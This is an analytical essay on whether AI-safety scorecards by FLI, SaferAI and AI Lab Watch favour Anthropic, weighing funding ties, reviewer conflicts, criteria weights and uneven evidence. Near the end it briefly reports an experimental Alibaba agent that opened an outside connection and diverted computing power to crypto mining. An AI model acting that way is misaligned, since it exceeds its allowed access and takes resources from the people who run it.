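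The 0.9 is probably the less meaningful of the two figures. SaferAI's scores are for 2025 documents, so they are closer in time to the Winter 2025 edition, which uses evidence up to November 8, 2025. By Summer 2026, Meta had published a new framework and risen in FLI's ranking, while xAI had fallen. FLI's order came to resemble SaferAI's after changes at the companies that SaferAI's 2025 scores could not have taken into account.

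The raters may agree because they share the same slant. This is a more serious concern than chance, since few people suspect them of grading at random. Scoring more companies would make chance a less likely explanation, but even a perfect correlation across fifty companies couldn't rule out a shared slant.

### What the raters take from one another

FLI, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch are not independent raters, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each picked its own criteria and found its own facts. A mistake by one would then be unlikely to turn up in the others' results.

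The connection was closest in the Summer 2025 edition, when the Future of Life Institute credited SaferAI with the analysis for the whole Safety Frameworks domain, a sixth of the overall score. SaferAI published its own ratings around the same time. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter then described those ratings as similar to the findings of its new index, with Anthropic first and OpenAI second. Readers might have taken SaferAI's ratings as a second opinion, although SaferAI had worked on both.

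By Summer 2026 the arrangement was looser, because FLI's reviewers did all the scoring themselves. If the reviewers weigh the indicators in a domain equally, the material borrowed from SaferAI and AI Lab Watch bears on about 21% of the overall score (16.7% for Safety Frameworks and 4.2% for the Existential Safety indicator on technical research).

But Anthropic's first place at FLI does not depend on anything FLI borrowed from the other two raters. If we leave out both domains and convert the Summer 2026 letters for the other four to numbers, Anthropic averages 2.83, OpenAI 2.25, Google DeepMind 2.18 and Meta 1.15. These averages are rough because the published letters are rounded, but Anthropic would stay first whatever the unrounded scores were.

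The scores in those four domains are still dependent in a subtler way, because all three raters work largely from what companies publish and are most concerned about catastrophic risks. In the sum S = P + F + C + E, shared criteria shift C in the same direction for every rater, and shared documents do the same for E. The scores can therefore agree even where P, the part for actual practice, is quite different.

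FLI has some evidence that the other two lack, particularly its company survey and outside benchmark results. The benchmarks are probably the most useful of these for checking the ranking, because a company cannot improve its results just by describing its policies at greater length.

Anthropic's three first places should count as more than one piece of evidence but clearly fewer than three. They make it unlikely that Anthropic leads because of one eccentric grader or an arithmetic error, but they don't do much to rule out the possibility that the scorecards reward the same things because the people who built them share a view of AI risk.

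### Meta and Google DeepMind

The raters disagree most about Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 21% and Meta 5%, and FLI's Winter 2025 edition gave Google DeepMind 2.08 and Meta 1.10.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rater measures. SaferAI counts only explicit commitments in a framework. Meta's framework made more explicit commitments on risk modeling (working out step by step how a model could lead to a disaster) and more detailed ones on monitoring models after release. Meta scored 41% on risk modeling, the highest of the 12 companies. Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other raters also give credit for published research and for the documents that accompany each model, so Stelling and colleagues see the rankings as complementary.

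AI Lab Watch's numbers support this. When each category score is multiplied by its weight, most of Google DeepMind's lead of about 16 points comes from work that a company can skip and still write an excellent framework. Risk assessment, which is mostly about whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities, accounts for 7.6 points, and publishing and supporting safety research accounts for another 3.9.

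Scope is a less complete explanation for FLI. Its Safety Frameworks domain covers the same kind of document as SaferAI, under the same four headings, so a difference in scope should mostly disappear there. Yet in Winter 2025, FLI's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C+ in that domain and Meta a D+. Scope could still explain most of the difference between the two scorecards, because that full letter contributes only about 0.17 to the companies' overall gap of 0.98, but it cannot explain why the two groups of reviewers ranked the same two companies' frameworks differently.

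One likely reason is that SaferAI checks whether a commitment is present, not whether it is any good. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a company that earns points for defining a danger threshold but sets it too high to catch a dangerous model before release. FLI made nearly the same complaint about Meta in Winter 2025. It praised the framework's thresholds and risk modeling, but objected that Meta had set the trigger for safety measures too high and left it unclear who makes decisions. SaferAI's method would give credit for the thresholds and risk modeling and, by design, largely overlook the problem with the trigger.

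Alternatively, FLI's reviewers may have read Google DeepMind's framework generously because they already thought well of its research. This would be a halo effect, in which a general impression of a company influences grades on separate items. The published averages fit this explanation and the previous one equally well, and FLI does not release the individual grades that might help distinguish them. By Summer 2026, Google DeepMind's C in the domain was only a third of a letter grade above Meta's C-.

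SaferAI gave Meta 27% for analyzing and evaluating risks, and gave Anthropic and xAI 21% each. These scores weaken one version of the accusation, that raters from the safety community mark Meta down wherever they can. This group of criteria makes up only a quarter of the total, but it includes setting limits on acceptable risk, where a rater worried about catastrophe could easily have favored Anthropic.

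## What the public record shows about money, jobs and shared beliefs

The three raters might share a slant because they depend on the same people. Public records tie all three to Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. The records also tie raters to Google DeepMind, xAI and the Abu Dhabi company G42, but critics have focused much less on those links.

A tie matters more when fewer steps separate the rater from the developer. A tie is *direct* when the rater, or someone who runs it, advises it or grades for it, has invested in the developer, worked for it, advised it or married someone there. A tie is *indirect* when it runs through a third party, such as a shared donor, and *social* when people only know each other or hold similar views.

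### Jaan Tallinn's investments and gifts

Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, also helped found the Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose *Our people* page lists him as one of five board members. He led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). This direct tie is the strongest on record between FLI, which picks the indicators and collects the evidence, and Anthropic, which ranks first.

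Tallinn did not take a seat on Anthropic's board and argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* says Tallinn attends the board as an observer, but cites no document for this. How much of Anthropic he still owns is also unknown, and matters more. Someone who sold all their shares years ago has much less reason to care about the company's grade than someone who still holds a large stake in a listed company.

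He has questioned Anthropic's work despite his investment. He told Semafor that Anthropic was "way more safety conscious than any of the labs that I've seen", but he also said he wasn't sure that it, or anyone, should be building such models. He wanted governments to cap the computing power that companies may use to train them. He had invested in AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care", and by 2023 he thought the plan had failed.

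Tallinn's gifts reach the raters mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which publishes a list of the grants it has recommended. For SaferAI, the list shows $214,000 in 2022, $95,000 in 2024 and $200,000 in 2025, all from Tallinn, plus up to $111,000 more in 2025 if SaferAI raised money elsewhere. The list doesn't prove that these grants were paid. It is plausible from these figures that Tallinn is SaferAI's main funder, as *Who Funds the Watchdogs* says, but we would need SaferAI's full accounts to confirm it.

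The same list shows $640,000 for FLI in 2019 and 2020, including $377,000 listed under Tallinn's name. All of those rounds predate Anthropic, so his seat on the board is a better reason for concern about FLI than his listed gifts.

SaferAI's tie to Anthropic through Tallinn is indirect, and he doesn't choose the grants alone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a regularly changing group of independent assessors, who take guidance from the funders' priorities but can depart from them. Twelve assessors took part in the 2025 round for Tallinn, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. One was Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

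A rater who wanted to please Tallinn would also have trouble guessing which scores he would prefer. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide for donors in the field, lists speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI among his priorities. In the 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended just over $1 million of his money for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced models. It has also recommended several grants from him to the Center for AI Safety, which endorsed the November statement calling Anthropic unsafe. Tallinn clearly funds people who want to stop the company he invested in, though this doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

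### SaferAI's reported adviser and its work for G42

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* says that an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its ratings method, which would be a direct tie if true. The paper is the only source for this claim and doesn't name the researcher. An adviser on method could more easily skew the criteria than raise a particular grade. For example, the adviser could suggest that SaferAI give more weight to something Anthropic already does.

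SaferAI's tie to G42 is much better documented, but critics of the scorecards have hardly mentioned it. G42 launched its safety framework in February 2025 (Cabral, 2025, *Abu Dhabi’s G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern over regulation*). G42 says on its website that it built the framework "in collaboration with SaferAI and METR", and in its press release it credits the two groups with insights that "helped shape the governance and risk mitigation strategies". Later that year, SaferAI graded the framework and ranked it third of twelve.

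This is the clearest case of a rater grading something it helped develop. Whether G42 paid for the help is not public, but even unpaid advisers like to see their advice do well. The score may not reflect favoritism, though. SaferAI knows what its own checklist rewards, and a company that takes its advice will probably include those things in its framework. The framework could then deserve every point under SaferAI's criteria and still have had an advantage that Meta and Google DeepMind did not.

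To produce G42's three-point lead over Meta through generous grading, SaferAI would have had to raise G42's score from 25% to 50% on about eight of the 65 criteria. The average criterion carries about 1.5% of the total, so each such increase adds just under 0.4 points. A skeptic can look for these increases in SaferAI's published scores. It would have been cleaner for someone outside SaferAI to grade G42.

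SaferAI also has a loose connection to FLI's panel through GovAI, a research center on AI governance. GovAI lists SaferAI's head of research, Malcolm Murray, as an affiliate, and FLI reviewer Robert Trager leads GovAI's work on international governance. This connects the two raters but is not evidence of a tie to any developer.

### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman described AI Lab Watch as unfunded when it launched in April 2024, but that probably did not stay true. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $371,000 for the project, again from Tallinn. That is more than it recommended for SaferAI that year, even including the matching money. So all three scorecards have had some support from Tallinn or a fund he backs.

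The list does not show when AI Lab Watch received the money. The grant may have come too late to influence the scores from July 2025, although hoping for a grant can create the same incentive as having one. In either case, the tie to Anthropic is indirect.

Stein-Perlman also has social ties to people at Anthropic, though the contact he describes was a complaint. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said he had "made some folks at Anthropic aware" of certain concerns (*Zach Stein-Perlman*). His published work is not especially gentle either. *Zach Stein-Perlman*, the profile that collects his posts, lists one from June 2025 titled "AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims". He states on his site that powerful AI may cause an existential catastrophe. Anthropic's founders share this belief, and it shaped what he chose to measure.

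### Holden Karnofsky and the largest donor

Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving when it was called Open Philanthropy, has the closest personal ties to Anthropic of anyone in the funding argument. He is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband to work on the company’s AI* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025), he joined the company in January 2025 and works on its Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy is the safety framework that SaferAI grades.

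Karnofsky's ties to the scorecards are much weaker. He doesn't run or grade for any of the three, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* identifies no grant from Coefficient Giving to any of them. The article does report that his former employer, Open Philanthropy, provided nearly half of the Center for AI Safety's operating revenue in 2022 and 2023. His link to a grade is therefore indirect: his former employer funded a center whose benchmarks count toward one of FLI's six domains. The center has also publicly called Anthropic unsafe.

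Mathews and Goldman report that Karnofsky also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. If old connections through Open Philanthropy were enough to raise a grade, they should have raised OpenAI's too.

The article gives $336 million first as Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety since 2017, and later as its spending on all causes since 2011. The second version can't be right, because TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* puts the organization's total since 2014 at about $7 billion. The article also calls a $37.8 billion pledge by Anthropic's founders "roughly seven times" the $336 million, when it is about 112 times. The claim that Coefficient Giving supplies 30 to 40 percent of AI safety funding is a rough estimate at best, because it depends on the same $336 million.

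This donor is very large, and AI fortunes will soon add to the money available. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to bring American philanthropy around $40 billion a year. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he said in an interview that TNW quotes. If Anthropic's employees become major donors to the raters, the indirect ties will get stronger, but that would affect future editions of the scorecards, not the grades already published.

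### The seven FLI reviewers

The reviewers assign the grades, so their ties matter more than a distant donor's. The Future of Life Institute lists no posts for them at the companies it rates. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended grants from Jaan Tallinn to groups that four of the reviewers lead or have led, and to institutions where two others work.

| Reviewer | Main posts | Recommended grants from Tallinn |
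|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley; directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI | $2.7 million for the center, a researcher there and a support program, 2020–2023 |
| David Krueger | University of Montreal; Mila, a Quebec AI institute | $1 million for his former group at Cambridge, 2021 |
| Sneha Revanur | Founder and president of Encode | $566,000 for Encode, 2024–2025 |
| Robert Trager | Directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative; GovAI | $311,000 for the Oxford initiative, 2025; $1.6 million for GovAI, 2021–2026 |
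| Tegan Maharaj | HEC Montréal; Mila | $4 million for a program at Mila, 2024 |
| Sharon Li | University of Wisconsin–Madison | $309,000 for the university, 2022, with no researcher named |
| Yi Zeng | Renmin University; Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | None |

The table leaves out matching pledges. The last three rows mean little, because a grant to a large institute or university may never reach a particular professor. The first four matter more, because those reviewers run or ran what the grants supported. FLI describes its panel as free of conflicts of interest, but a careful declaration would have included these grants and the donor's seat on FLI's board.

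These ties to Anthropic are still indirect, and the best test case is evidence against favoritism. Krueger's research group was the named recipient of $1 million, and he later signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. One case is weak evidence, and the grant was five years old, but he clearly did not feel obliged to be kind to a company in which Tallinn had invested.

The reviewers' stated views are mostly hostile to the whole industry. Russell said in July, in a comment the Future of Life Institute published with the index, that companies are now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Krueger initiated the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk and was a founding research director of Britain's AI Security Institute. He welcomed recent gestures by chief executives toward a coordinated pause but said they still weren't telling people how urgent the danger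 is.

The others are harder to classify. Li studies how to make deployed AI reliable, Maharaj's lab works on ecological risk and responsible AI, and Revanur's group campaigns on algorithmic bias and larger risks. Trager works on international governance. His biography says he "regularly advises government and industry leaders" but doesn't name the companies. If he has advised a company that FLI rates, that would be a direct tie, and probably a more serious one than an old grant.

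Zeng is founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, directs a Beijing laboratory on safe AI, chairs a committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and serves on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. Anyone who suspects Western reviewers of favoring Anthropic has similar reason to ask whether Zeng favors the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

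Zeng could in principle have put Z.ai ahead of xAI. One generous reviewer out of three could add a third of a point to an overall score, and Z.ai's lead was only 0.23. But there is no sign that this happened. Zeng probably didn't grade all six domains, and Z.ai still received only a D-. As with Russell and Krueger, the suspicion is based on posts and funders that make bias possible.

### Ties that predict a different ranking

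If ties determine grades, Google DeepMind should get very good grades from FLI. Krakovna, one of FLI's five board members, has long worked as a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, though FLI's list of its people mentions only her seat on the board. Working for a company is at least as direct a tie as investing in one. Tallinn was also an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board, according to Semafor. Google bought the company in 2014, so his investment is probably no longer relevant.

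Yet FLI ranks Google DeepMind third, 0.27 points behind OpenAI, even though Google DeepMind has a researcher on FLI's board and OpenAI has no confirmed financial tie. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, called Tallinn an early backer of OpenAI. Semafor later reported that he had offered to support its safety research and met its staff regularly but never put money in. Semafor's account is more specific and draws on an interview with Tallinn, so it is more reliable.

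Elon Musk's case is even harder to reconcile with the accusation. In 2015 he gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million for grants to AI safety researchers, which first made FLI a significant funder in the field. He also signed its 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. xAI, which he founded that year, still got an F from FLI in Summer 2026. FLI listed no progress for the company and found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

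The F rules out the simplest version of the accusation, that FLI favors its donors. It doesn't prove that FLI ignores money, because the gift was eleven years old by then, and old donors can become embarrassing to recipients or fall out with them.

FLI is also publicly at odds with every leading company in the AI race. Anthropic did not sign the 2023 pause letter. Its co-founder Jack Clark told Semafor that the company has a policy of not signing petitions, and Tallinn said he was disappointed. When FLI released its July 2026 index, Tegmark said that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff", Axios reported. FLI's hostility to the race does not appear to have determined the grades, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the top three places, far ahead of Mistral, which has much less to do with that race.

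FLI's agreement with Anthropic about the danger of AI could raise the company's grade, and their disagreement over the race to build it could lower the grade. These ties alone don't show which effect is stronger, or whether either exists.

### Who pays for the tests behind the grades

The same few donors also support many of the groups that test AI models directly. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* made this point with examples, but a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning counted. (FLI reviewer Sharon Li was a program chair of that conference, which shows how easy it is to find connections in this field that mean nothing.)

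*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 75 system cards, the technical documents that developers publish alongside their models. It matched every evaluation cited in the cards to the organization that carried it out and to that organization's funders. Developers did 68% of the 519 evaluations internally, and outsiders did the other 166 or so, about two per card.

The same outside groups repeatedly evaluated models from different developers, and in some cases a developer had helped to fund the group that evaluated its models. The researchers found that funding was significantly more concentrated among a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources than would be expected by chance. They could count only what evaluators and funders disclose, so the true network may differ.

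These findings support the general worry about dependence on a few donors, but they don't cover scorecards. An evaluator tests a model, often with the developer's permission, while a scorecard grades the developer. The findings matter indirectly to FLI's grades, because its reviewers give credit for outside testing. If a developer pays for a favorable test, the reviewers may give it credit even if they don't favor the developer themselves.

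The paper's findings also aren't specific to Anthropic. When the same evaluators work for several developers, a shared donor gives them little reason to prefer one of those developers to another, but it could help those developers against ones outside the network. One example is the AI Safety Fund, which has more than $10 million for safety research and independent evaluation. Its backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Tallinn, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the top three in FLI's index, but Microsoft scored only 3% at AI Lab Watch.

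Groups that try to become independent of this network often remain partly tied to it. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* presents METR as an evaluator that deliberately moved away from the dominant source of money. METR may have moved away from Coefficient Giving, but in 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $775,000 from Tallinn for METR, with up to $1.4 million more in matching funds.

### How well the ties predict the rankings

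The next table lists each company's known ties and its rank in FLI's Summer 2026 index, SaferAI's 2025 paper and AI Lab Watch's July 2025 scores. It includes every company in FLI's index, plus any others with a known tie that SaferAI or AI Lab Watch graded.

| Developer | FLI | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Direct: board member led its first large funding round. **1st of 9** | Indirect: shared backer, Tallinn. Direct if the reported adviser exists. **1st of 12** | Indirect: shared backer, Tallinn. Social: contacts on its staff. **1st of 7** |
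| OpenAI | None confirmed. **2nd** | None known. **2nd** | None known. **3rd** |
| Google DeepMind | Direct: board member's job there; Tallinn's old investment. **3rd** | Indirect and old: Tallinn. **5th** | Indirect and old: Tallinn. **2nd** |
| Meta | None known. **4th** | None known. **4th** | None known. **4th** |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | Social at most: a reviewer's posts in Beijing. **5th, 6th, 8th** | Not rated | Only DeepSeek rated, none known. **7th** |
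| xAI | Direct but old: founder's gift in 2015. **7th** | None known. **Joint 8th** | None known. **Joint 5th** |
| Mistral | None known. **9th** | Not rated | Not rated |
| G42 | Not rated | Direct: helped write its framework. **3rd** | Not rated |

On FLI's scorecard, the companies with direct ties came first, third and seventh, so their ranks add up to 11. Three of the nine companies picked at random would have ranks adding up to 11 or less in 16 of the 84 possible picks, or 19%, which is weak evidence of a pattern. The result depends heavily on whether Musk's gift is too old to count. Without it, the remaining two companies came first and third, and only 2 of the 36 possible pairs, or about 6%, would do at least as well.

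Ties and scores match more closely at SaferAI. Leaving aside Tallinn's old DeepMind investment, the companies with ties are Anthropic and G42, which rank first and third out of twelve. This would be fairly surprising if ties had nothing to do with scores, since only 2 of the 66 possible pairs (3%) rank at least that high.

But both ties would predict a better score even if the grader had no connection to the developer. Tallinn invested in Anthropic because he thought its founders took safety seriously, and G42 sought help from a group that knows what a good framework contains.

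OpenAI's rankings are the strongest evidence against an explanation based on ties. OpenAI has no confirmed tie to any of the three raters, yet two ranked it second and the other ranked it third. Meta also has no known ties, and all three ranked it fourth, ahead of several companies that no one has accused the raters of disliking. Ties might explain part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, but they explain the rest of the order poorly.

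The evidence behind the table is also uneven. Critics have spent years looking for links between Anthropic and the safety community, and far less time looking for links to Meta, Alibaba or Mistral, so "none known" can mean that nobody has checked. A list of the companies Trager advises or a statement of what Tallinn still owns could change FLI's column considerably.

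## Which criteria and what evidence earn the points

OpenAI ranks near the top without any known tie to the raters, so ties alone explain little about the rankings. A scorecard can still favor a developer if the rater chose criteria that suit that developer or learned more about it than about its rivals. FLI publishes its indicators and the evidence its reviewers saw, so outsiders can check much of this.

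### Four kinds of indicator

A few of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators require a company's models to behave well in a test that someone else designed. The rest require the company to adopt a practice, publish something, or support the safety community's work and views. The shares below are again based on the assumption that reviewers weigh the indicators within each domain equally.

| What earns credit | Indicators | Share of overall score | Which ones |
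|---|---|---|---|
| Measured model behavior | 4 | 7% | Two Stanford benchmarks, TrustLLM, and the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks |
| Documented practice | 22 | 68% | Five on testing for danger; five on fine-tuning, watermarks, privacy, incidents and military use; four on safety frameworks; three on existential safety; three on company structure and whistleblowing; signing the EU code of practice and the 2024 Seoul commitments |
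| Disclosure | 6 | 14% | System prompts, intended model behavior, the whistleblowing policy, methods for drawing out a model's hidden abilities, the G7 report, serious incidents |
| Agreement or cooperation | 5 | 11% | Supporting outside safety research, answering FLI's survey, endorsing the Superintelligence Statement, acknowledging extreme risks, engaging with safety laws |

The boundaries are debatable. Documented practice includes what a company has done, such as hiring outsiders to test a model, and what it has only promised to do in a safety framework. It also includes having a strategy for existential safety. A company that thinks the danger is imaginary is unlikely to write one, so that indicator could reasonably count as agreement, which would raise the last group's share to 15%.

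However you classify the criteria, measured behavior counts for very little of the score. Most of the score depends on what a company has written down, which favors developers with large policy and safety teams. That helps Anthropic, but also OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Points for agreeing and cooperating

The five indicators in the last row of the table are the most obvious candidates for skewed criteria, and they carry too little weight to account for Anthropic's lead. For them to produce its whole 0.38 lead over OpenAI, Anthropic would have to outscore OpenAI by about 3.5 grade points on each, which is nearly the distance from an A to an F. The evidence on the two companies differs by much less than that.

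Supporting outside safety research is the largest of the five indicators, at about 4% of the total. The Future of Life Institute checks whether companies provide mentoring, money and special access to models. Its example of mentoring is MATS, a program that trains people for careers in AI safety, so the indicator favors companies that are already part of the community. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all supply MATS mentors.

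Anthropic's funding record doesn't stand out. FLI lists a $7.5 million commitment from OpenAI to an alignment research fund and a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. For Anthropic, it lists a four-month fellowship with funding and free use of its models, usually worth $1,000 per researcher. FLI found no mentoring or grant program at the other six companies. It noted that DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral give researchers deep access by releasing model weights, and that DeepSeek also publishes intermediate versions from training.

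FLI counts answering its survey as an indicator in its own right. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered in 2026. Rewarding this separately is odd, because a company that answers already benefits from the extra evidence on its grading sheet, but the indicator is only about 1.7% of the total.

The criterion that most directly tests agreement with FLI is support for the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. FLI lists the statement among its own projects, so a company can earn credit from FLI by endorsing FLI's position. This criterion is poorly suited to favoring Anthropic, which has a policy of not signing petitions. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), which announced the previous edition's results for FLI, named one chief executive of a graded company who had signed, the head of Z.ai.

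Signing the statement doesn't seem to have raised Z.ai's grade much. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), Z.ai received a C- for Information Sharing, the domain that includes the statement, and DeepSeek received the same grade.

Mistral clearly loses points for not acknowledging extreme risks, and FLI describes it as the most dismissive of the nine companies. But acknowledging the risks does not appear to earn many points by itself. Reviewers noted that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI speak about the risks while their companies behave differently, and the reviewers gave xAI a D for the domain. xAI should have scored higher if reviewers simply rewarded people who share their fears.

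Anthropic has its clearest advantage in engagement with safety laws. Reviewers credited it with generally positive engagement and criticized OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53, reversing its position on an Illinois bill within a month, and having links to Leading the Future, a political action committee. Someone who thinks these laws are bad could fairly object that FLI is grading companies on their politics. But even if Anthropic beat OpenAI by two full letters here, its overall score would rise by only about 0.03 relative to OpenAI's.

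### Existential Safety

The Existential Safety domain makes up a sixth of the score and is the part of the index closest to the safety community's central worry. In Summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ in this domain, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F.

Grades in the domain are so low that it adds little to any developer's overall score. A D+ adds only about 0.22. Dropping the domain would slightly widen Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, from 0.38 to about 0.46, because the two have the same grade in it and the other five domains would each count for more.

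The domain's definitions probably favor Anthropic most in research. FLI counts publications that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misuse or from models that pursue the wrong goals. It leaves out papers on hallucination (models making things up), even though this is a safety problem for anyone who relies on a chatbot's medical advice. By this count, Anthropic has 46 publications since 2023, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9, Alibaba Cloud 4, and the other four companies none. Including all work on reliability would probably change the counts, particularly for the companies with none.

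The grading sheets are sharply critical of Anthropic in places. On its existential safety strategy, FLI's staff told reviewers that the company had "arguably become the leading driver of the superintelligence race", which is a judgment in what is supposed to be a summary of evidence. One reviewer who shared Anthropic's concern about catastrophe still argued at length against relying on the company's preferred remedy, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), because "detection is not prevention". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has published an essay urging faster progress in interpretability.

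A critic could still argue that the panel was too generous. An F on FLI's scale is for companies that have no credible strategy or whose conduct increases exposure to catastrophic risk. Reviewers accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing toward recursive self-improvement and found that neither had an explicit strategy, which seems to fit that description. The panel said it graded them higher because of their research and support for outside researchers. If the panel had given both an F, each would have lost at least 0.22, and the gap between them would have stayed about the same.

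### Changing the weights

Reweighting the domains tests this more directly. The next table shows averages of the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 letter grades, converted to numbers, under two alternative sets of weights. It also lists the letter grades for Current Harms alone. The last column excludes all five agreement and cooperation indicators by leaving out the two domains that contain them.

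| Developer | FLI's overall score | Current Harms only | Risk Assessment, Current Harms and Safety Frameworks | Without Existential Safety and Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | 2.57 | 2.68 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.20 | 2.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D- | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C- | 0.80 | 0.78 |
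| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Anthropic stays first in every column. When only Current Harms is counted, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overtake Meta and stay well above xAI. When only Risk Assessment, Current Harms and Safety Frameworks are counted, the top four developers keep their order, as do nearly all the developers below them.

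These averages are a little too low, because FLI seems to round down. It prints OpenAI's 2.28 as a C, although a C+ starts at 2.3, and every company's published score is higher than the average of its six letters. The true domain scores probably lie between the printed letter and the one above it. Within that range, Google DeepMind could pass OpenAI in the three-domain column, but no company could pass Anthropic in any column.

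Risk Assessment is the only domain where OpenAI beats Anthropic, so OpenAI could come first only if that domain counted for far more than it does now. Both companies got a C+ there, which means OpenAI's lead must be less than 0.4. If the other domains split the remaining weight equally, Risk Assessment would have to make up at least 57% of the total, compared with 17% now. A rater could defend a heavy weight on testing, but few would give it that much.

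The order in the lower half of the table depends much more on which criteria count. Counting only present harms would put two Chinese developers above Meta, roughly as critics of the community's priorities might expect. That result is uncertain because FLI had no scores for Meta's Muse Spark model on any of the four benchmarks. In the Winter 2025 edition, Meta and Alibaba Cloud both received a D+ for Current Harms and Z.ai received a D. Anthropic also led the domain in that edition.

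So FLI's choice of weights for its six domains is not why Anthropic came first. That rules out one kind of skewed criteria, probably the easiest to arrange, but not others. Anthropic might have done badly on domains the scorecard leaves out, such as the race toward self-improving AI or the concentration of power, and reweighting the existing grades can't show how it would have scored.

Reweighting also does not detect favoritism. If a reviewer who liked Anthropic raised each of its grades by a third of a letter, its average would rise by the same amount under any weights.

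### Silence on the grading sheet

Four of the nine companies, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, didn't answer the 2026 survey, and they took the bottom four places. Cumming reported that the previous edition also had five participants, out of eight companies. Not answering may have lowered the four companies' scores, but companies with little to report also have less reason to reply.

The survey matters most for practices that have little or no public evidence. Sixteen of its 35 questions are about whistleblowing. Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a full whistleblowing policy, but Google DeepMind and Meta described theirs in the survey, so reviewers could take them into account. They gave Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+ for Governance & Accountability. If the two companies had not responded to the survey, reviewers would have had much less information about them, even if the companies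 treated their staff exactly the same way.

Z.ai is an even better example. It told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that it logs everything its own employees do with its models, keeps the logs for at least 30 days, and monitors suspicious outputs live. None of this was public. Alibaba Cloud or Mistral might do the same, but under internal monitoring FLI wrote only that it had found no public plan from either company.

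Z.ai answered but still failed Existential Safety and Governance & Accountability, while Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer, got a D- for governance. FLI praised Z.ai's preparations for incidents and its controls on internal use, but a few good answers evidently weren't enough for the reviewers. Unequal evidence probably explains some of the gap between the top and bottom of the table, but it is unlikely to explain Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, since both answered.

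Reviewers disagreed about how to interpret the lack of evidence on governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three companies, which have no written policy, got an F. Meta, which has one, got a D+, even though reviewers criticized it for enforcing an agreement that stops a former insider from speaking against it. Reviewers thus gave more weight to having a policy than to having no known scandal. This is defensible, because people may not report problems at a company that gives them no safe way to do so.

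FLI cannot grade some important practices at any company. For example, it does not grade spending on protecting model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. It also has to assume that official reports are truthful, so a company that exaggerated its testing in a technical document would probably earn points for it.

Publicity doesn't always help a company. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool for espionage, and FLI lists this under major incidents. FLI also lists an incident in which an experimental Alibaba agent opened a connection to an outside server and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. The developers described the incident in their own paper, and reviewers credited Alibaba with handling it properly. Companies that hide their incidents avoid such entries, so unequal evidence can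 put more open companies at a disadvantage on this indicator.

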